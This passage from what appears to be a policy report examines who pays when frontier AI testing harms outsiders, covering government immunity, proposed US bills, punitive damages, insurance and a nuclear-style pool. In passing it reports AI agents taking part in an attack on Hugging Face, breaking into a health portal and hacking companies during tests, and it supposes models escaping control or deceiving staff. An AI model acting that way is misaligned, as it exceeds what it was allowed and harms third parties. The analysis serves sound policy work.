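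Political pressure can lead a government to compensate people who have no legal claim. The investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, owing about 11,600 investors £237 million, and an official inquiry found serious failures in the Financial Conduct Authority's supervision. The investors couldn't sue the regulator for negligence, but the government created a scheme that paid many of them 80% of their investment, up to £68,000. A single maintainer would have far less political influence than thousands of pensioners.

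Parliament has not given AISI the kind of immunity the FCA has. It could give similar protection to the officials who run the proposed AI Growth Lab, much as Utah's law protects the state.

In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many such suits but makes an exception for discretionary decisions. The exception does not apply if a binding rule required a specific action and the official did not take it. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether that kind of choice involves weighing policy considerations, such as safety against cost. If it does, the government is immune.

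In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed it without first receiving safety data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials had no discretion to skip that step. A U.S. regulator that only permits a test can therefore be liable if it ignores a mandatory check. This gives agencies an unfortunate reason to write vague rules, since detailed ones make them easier to sue.

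A member state that breaks EU law can be liable for the harm, even if national law would protect it. The injured person must show that the rule it broke was meant to give her rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused her loss. Claims against supervisors often fail on the first condition. In *Peter Paul v Germany* (2004), depositors in a failed bank blamed poor supervision, but the EU's top court held that the banking directives gave them no right to compensation for it.

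A person hurt in an AI sandbox might do better than the depositors, because the AI Act expressly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If an authority knew that a lift door was crushing people and did nothing to stop the test, the courier could argue that the AI Act's duty to address significant risks was meant to protect her. No court has decided this point, and a reasonable misjudgement by the authority would probably not be a serious enough breach. If the European Commission ran a test itself, she would sue the EU under a separate treaty rule with similar conditions.

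### Early access for the US government

The US government now also sees some frontier models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). By early August, the White House had finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

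Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite Politico reporting that the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. British access resumed after 17 days. If American officials test a model first, they test it when outsiders know least about how it behaves.

Suppose a federal agency gives an unreleased model internet access, and the model disables a hospital's computers in Ohio at a cost of $2 million. The hospital would argue that the agency ran the test carelessly. The agency would answer that its staff had weighed realism against safety, which is the kind of judgement the discretionary exception protects. The hospital would have a much better case if a written rule required the agency to keep the model off the internet and an employee had forgotten to do so.

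If an independent contractor ran the test, the Act would not make the government liable for the contractor's carelessness, so the hospital might have to sue the contractor instead. If the model got in by tricking a member of staff, the government could rely on another exception, for claims that arise from deceit.

The Act also excludes claims for injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if the careless decision was made in Washington. A software maintainer in Leeds harmed by an American test could not sue the US government under it, but an American harmed by a British test could bring a claim in England, though the court would normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. This difference matters more for AI than for most government work because tests that reach the internet can easily hurt people in other countries.

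The hospital could also sue the developer. Sharing a model voluntarily does not alone give a company the government's immunity, although a developer whose model met precise government instructions might claim some protection. A developer might want the agency to promise to cover its losses, but federal agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay without authority from Congress. The launch scheme has that authority, but an executive order cannot grant it.

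No publicly known term of the US framework assigns liability for harm during testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials were keeping the details private. The hospital therefore could not tell whether the framework required an isolated network, though its case against the government might depend on that.

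## Proposals for dividing the cost of advanced AI trials

Suppose the model that disabled an Ohio hospital's computers, at a cost of $2 million, had instead spread to 1,000 hospitals through software they all use. At the same cost per hospital, that one test would have caused $2 billion of harm. The $5 million of cover that California requires for test cars would pay for 0.25% of that.

No test has done damage on this scale, but several have already affected outside organizations. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents also broke into a private Australian government health portal, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May 2026.

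The largest possible loss is hard to estimate. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran argues that nobody can reliably state the probability or severity of many AI risks. Insurers usually estimate both from past losses.

A victim may also never learn who harmed her. An attack by an AI agent can look like the work of a human criminal, and the developer's logs may be the only evidence linking it to a test. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. A patient who gets dangerous advice can identify the local firm, but it is unsettled whether the American company owes her anything.

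### When strict liability should begin

Under strict liability, the hospitals would not have to prove carelessness. In *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truby and colleagues propose combining strict liability with sandbox testing. They fear that strict liability alone would amount to a ban on AI systems that are hard to test, because even a careful developer would have to pay for any harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023), the question of liability would arise under their proposal only after a system had passed its sandbox tests.

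The law professor Gabriel Weil is much less worried that strict liability would act as a ban. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If a project also benefits the public, the government can subsidise it directly instead of letting the developer leave others to bear the harm. Weil adds that negligence law requires developers only to follow established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards them for finding better ones. This reasoning works best for developers that can pay damages, because strict liability does little to deter those that can't.

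Delaying liability is especially hard to justify for frontier models, because much of the danger comes before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives the examples of a model escaping control and a model being stolen during development. Strict liability that began only after successful testing would not have helped Hugging Face.

Some recent American proposals would help people harmed during a test. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The hospitals would fit that description well.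 However, a trial participant might not count as a third party, and a model's actions might not count as unintended if it was obeying a criminal's instructions.

The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. If an evaluator's mistake let a model escape, the hospitals might want to sue the government too, but they would face its usual immunity for discretionary decisions. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

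Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, may be less useful for harm caused during a test. According to the text on congress.wiki, a claimant who blames a system's design must usually prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative by the time it sold or distributed the product. A developer may not have sold or distributed a model it is still testing. Neither proposal is law, and the AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

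The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill for state legislatures. It would class developing, training and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. According to the institute's summary, victims could sue for up to six years after discovering the injury, which would help those who take years to trace an attack to a test.

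### Extra damages for near misses

Even under strict liability, a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk earlier. When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

Weil imagines an AI system that deceives and pressures people into joining a risky drug trial. The trial injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total. A court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the 100 injured participants would receive another $20 million.

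*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a related post by Weil, argues that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The award must therefore be even larger when a smaller accident is unlikely to happen first. If only a quarter of such systems led to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $8 billion. Weil concedes that the method works poorly if catastrophes usually come without warning.

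Weil's proposal faces serious legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a rule Weil wants courts or legislatures to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, but in Weil's example they are 200 times that compensation. Some states, including California and New York, generally don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer with $100 million would lose the same amount whether the award was $200 million or $8 billion.

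A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can make it after seeing how the system failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but the award is very sensitive to errors in the estimate. If the jury put the risk at 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall by $1 billion.

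Another gap is that a court can add punitive damages only to an existing claim. In the UK incident of July 2026, the maintainer rejected the harmful code and apparently lost nothing, so there was no claim. A regulator could impose a fine in such cases before anyone is hurt.

### What insurers will cover

Weil would also require developers to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get coverage from an insurer or enough capital from investors could not deploy the model. This would give a say in deployment to an insurer, which is probably more cautious than the developer.

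Some insurers, however, want to cover less AI risk. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from certain policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. A developer could therefore hold an ordinary liability policy that pays nothing after an AI accident.

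Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Tran notes that major insurers are trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, advertised up to $50 million of cover for businesses that use AI agents. The largest reported amount is OpenAI's. Sources told the Financial Times in October 2025 that it had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although another source said the true figure was far lower. Even $300 million would pay for 15% of the hospitals' losses. These figures are more than a year old, and the market may have grown since.

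Insurers worry most about one fault causing many claims. A large insurer can survive a $400 million claim from a single customer. But if it has sold $5 million policies to 1,000 companies that all use the same model, one bad update could cost it $5 billion.

Insurers can charge careful providers lower premiums when mistakes are frequent enough to measure. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, propose insurance for AI legal advice in which a provider's premiums and deductibles depend on its measured performance. If one provider's system misses a filing deadline in 1 case in 200 and another's in 1 in 2,000, an insurer could detect the difference within months and charge the first provider more.

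Rare catastrophes provide far less data. Suppose an insurer covers 50 frontier model tests a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident. It would expect one accident every 20 years. After 60 years and 3,000 tests without one, it could say with 95% confidence only that the risk per test was below about 1 in 1,000, and the models would have changed many times by then.

An insurer could base its prices on visible precautions, such as an isolated network or real-time monitoring, and on near misses that developers must report. The researcher Cristian Trout has proposed that the government insure the risks private insurers won't cover, and set its fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own. Developers know the most about their models but have a reason to give low estimates of the risk, so Trout's scheme would reward honest answers.

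### A pool like the nuclear industry's

American nuclear operators already share the cost of very large accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute up to about $158 million for every reactor they run. With about 95 reactors, their contributions could total roughly $15 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

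The pool collects its money after an accident, so operators don't have to set aside billions of dollars in advance. But victims may have to wait, because an operator owes at most about $25 million a year per reactor, and paying the full contribution at that rate would take more than six years. No accident has yet drawn on the pool. The worst nuclear accident in American history, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million.

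Sharing the cost gives reactor operators a reason to monitor one another. Monitoring would be harder in an AI pool because the members would be rivals with secret models. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. In a pool of five, a $1 billion payment would cost each member $200 million, and one bankruptcy would remove a fifth of the money.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. Trout also supports limited liability with compulsory insurance. Weil objects to the limit on liability. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst accidents themselves or through private insurers.

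### Protection for firms that meet a standard

Some proposals would protect a developer from lawsuits if it met safety or disclosure standards. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers some immunity when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish technical details and known limitations.

A clear standard can make even a firm with little money careful, because meeting it removes the whole threat of a lawsuit. It also gives firms some certainty about what the law requires. But knowledge of AI safety changes quickly, and a developer might have little reason to fix a new danger that the standard does not cover.

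The larger problem is that victims could go uncompensated. If the developer of the model that hit the 1,000 hospitals had met the standard, neither it nor its insurer would owe anything, and the hospitals would bear the full $2 billion. A government could avoid this by offering the protection only to developers that pay into a no-fault fund like the one Tran proposes.

Some commenters told NTIA they doubted AI companies should get this kind of protection. Several wanted it for researchers who evaluate AI systems in good faith. These researchers often have little money, so the threat of a lawsuit could easily stop useful work. But if the protection covered harm to strangers as well as disputes with the developer, it could defeat a claim by a bystander like the maintainer.

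### Dividing a $2 billion loss

A government could combine several of these proposals. Suppose the hospitals lose $2 billion. If the developer pays the first $10 million, its insurer pays the next $500 million, and a pool of five developers pays the next $1 billion, the state or the hospitals must cover the remaining $490 million.

Suppose also that the accident had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and that a safeguard would have halved it. The safeguard prevents $1 million of expected harm. It saves the developer $5,000 of its own expected payment, $100,000 of its expected contribution to the pool, and $250,000 in premiums if the insurer lowers them to reflect the safeguard. The developer would therefore spend up to $355,000 on it, or up to $105,000 if the insurer can't see it.

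Moving the boundaries changes both the unpaid loss and the developer's incentive. The table assumes that the pool's members contribute equally after an accident and that the developer owes nothing beyond these layers:

| Arrangement | Developer's layer | Insurer | Pool | Left unpaid | Most the developer would spend if the insurer rewards the safeguard | If the insurer can't see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
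| Original layers | $10m | $500m | $1,000m | $490m | $355,000 | $105,000 |
| Developer pays the first $100m | $100m | $500m | $1,000m | $400m | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Only $300m of insurance is available | $10m | $300m | $1,000m | $690m | $255,000 | $105,000 |
| Larger pool | $10m | $500m | $1,490m | Nothing | $404,000 | $154,000 |
| No pool | $10m | $500m | Nothing | $1,490m | $255,000 | $5,000 |

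Making the developer pay the first $100 million encourages care even when the insurer knows little, but it makes no difference if the developer is a start-up with only $20 million. Under either arrangement, the start-up would lose everything, the insurer would pay $500 million, the other four pool members would pay $800 million, and victims would be left with $680 million of losses.

A larger pool covers the whole loss, but the developer's incentive rises only modestly because its rivals pay four fifths of the pool's bill. If the pool charged each member in advance for the expected cost of its own accidents, the developer would spend up to $755,000 under the original layers. To set those charges, the pool would need to know enough about each member's risk, a problem insurers also have.

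The table also helps to measure Weil's objection to limited liability. Without a limit, a rich developer would have to pay the last $490 million itself, so it would spend another $245,000 on the safeguard, but a developer with no money left would not. If the state promised to pay the $490 million without charge, the hospitals would be better off but the developer would be no more careful.

None of these changes helps a hospital that can't trace the attack to the test. If half of the $2 billion in losses were never traced, claims would total only $1 billion. The original layers could pay those claims in full, but the other $1 billion would go uncompensated.

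### Refusing an exemption when nobody can cover the loss

A regulator could refuse to exempt a test if nobody had committed to covering its plausible loss. In the example, officials would have to deal with the missing $490 million before the test. They could ask the developer to find more cover or make the test safer. If they thought the test was worth running anyway, they could ask the legislature to promise the remaining money.

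Making the test safer will often be the cheapest solution. A model on an isolated network is much less likely to reach 1,000 hospitals than one with open internet access. Some tests would become less realistic, but the UK institute resumed most of its work under tighter controls.

The rule would have to define a plausible loss. If the definition included every conceivable disaster, no frontier model test would qualify. Shavell's finding that firms should not always be required to hold enough assets to cover the full harm is another reason to avoid such a strict rule. If the threshold were a 0.1% probability, the regulator would count Weil's 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. No insurer or pool could cover that loss, so the regulator would refuse the exemption unless the developer reduced the risk.

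This rule would apply only to tests that need an exemption. AI companies can usually test models internally without permission, so a government worried about incidents like the Hugging Face attack would need broader powers, such as those in the draft SAFE AI Act.

Critics can fairly object that the rule would favour the largest firms. A rich company could cover a large loss itself, while a start-up running the same test would have to buy insurance. Insurers might charge new firms the most because they know the least about them. If established companies ran the industry pool, they might also set entry terms that kept rivals out.

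One reply is that the amount of insurance required would depend on the test, so a start-up running a small, isolated trial would need little. The largest companies tend to run the tests with the largest plausible losses, so the rule might stop them more often than it stops start-ups. Letting a start-up test without insurance also makes its potential victims subsidise it. If the government wants more competition, it can give small firms a fixed grant towards their premiums.

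These replies are weaker when a large and a small firm both need to run the same dangerous test. The regulator could reduce the large firm's advantage by approving the pool's entry terms and making self-insured companies set the money aside. Even so, some start-ups would probably have to work with a richer partner or give up the test.
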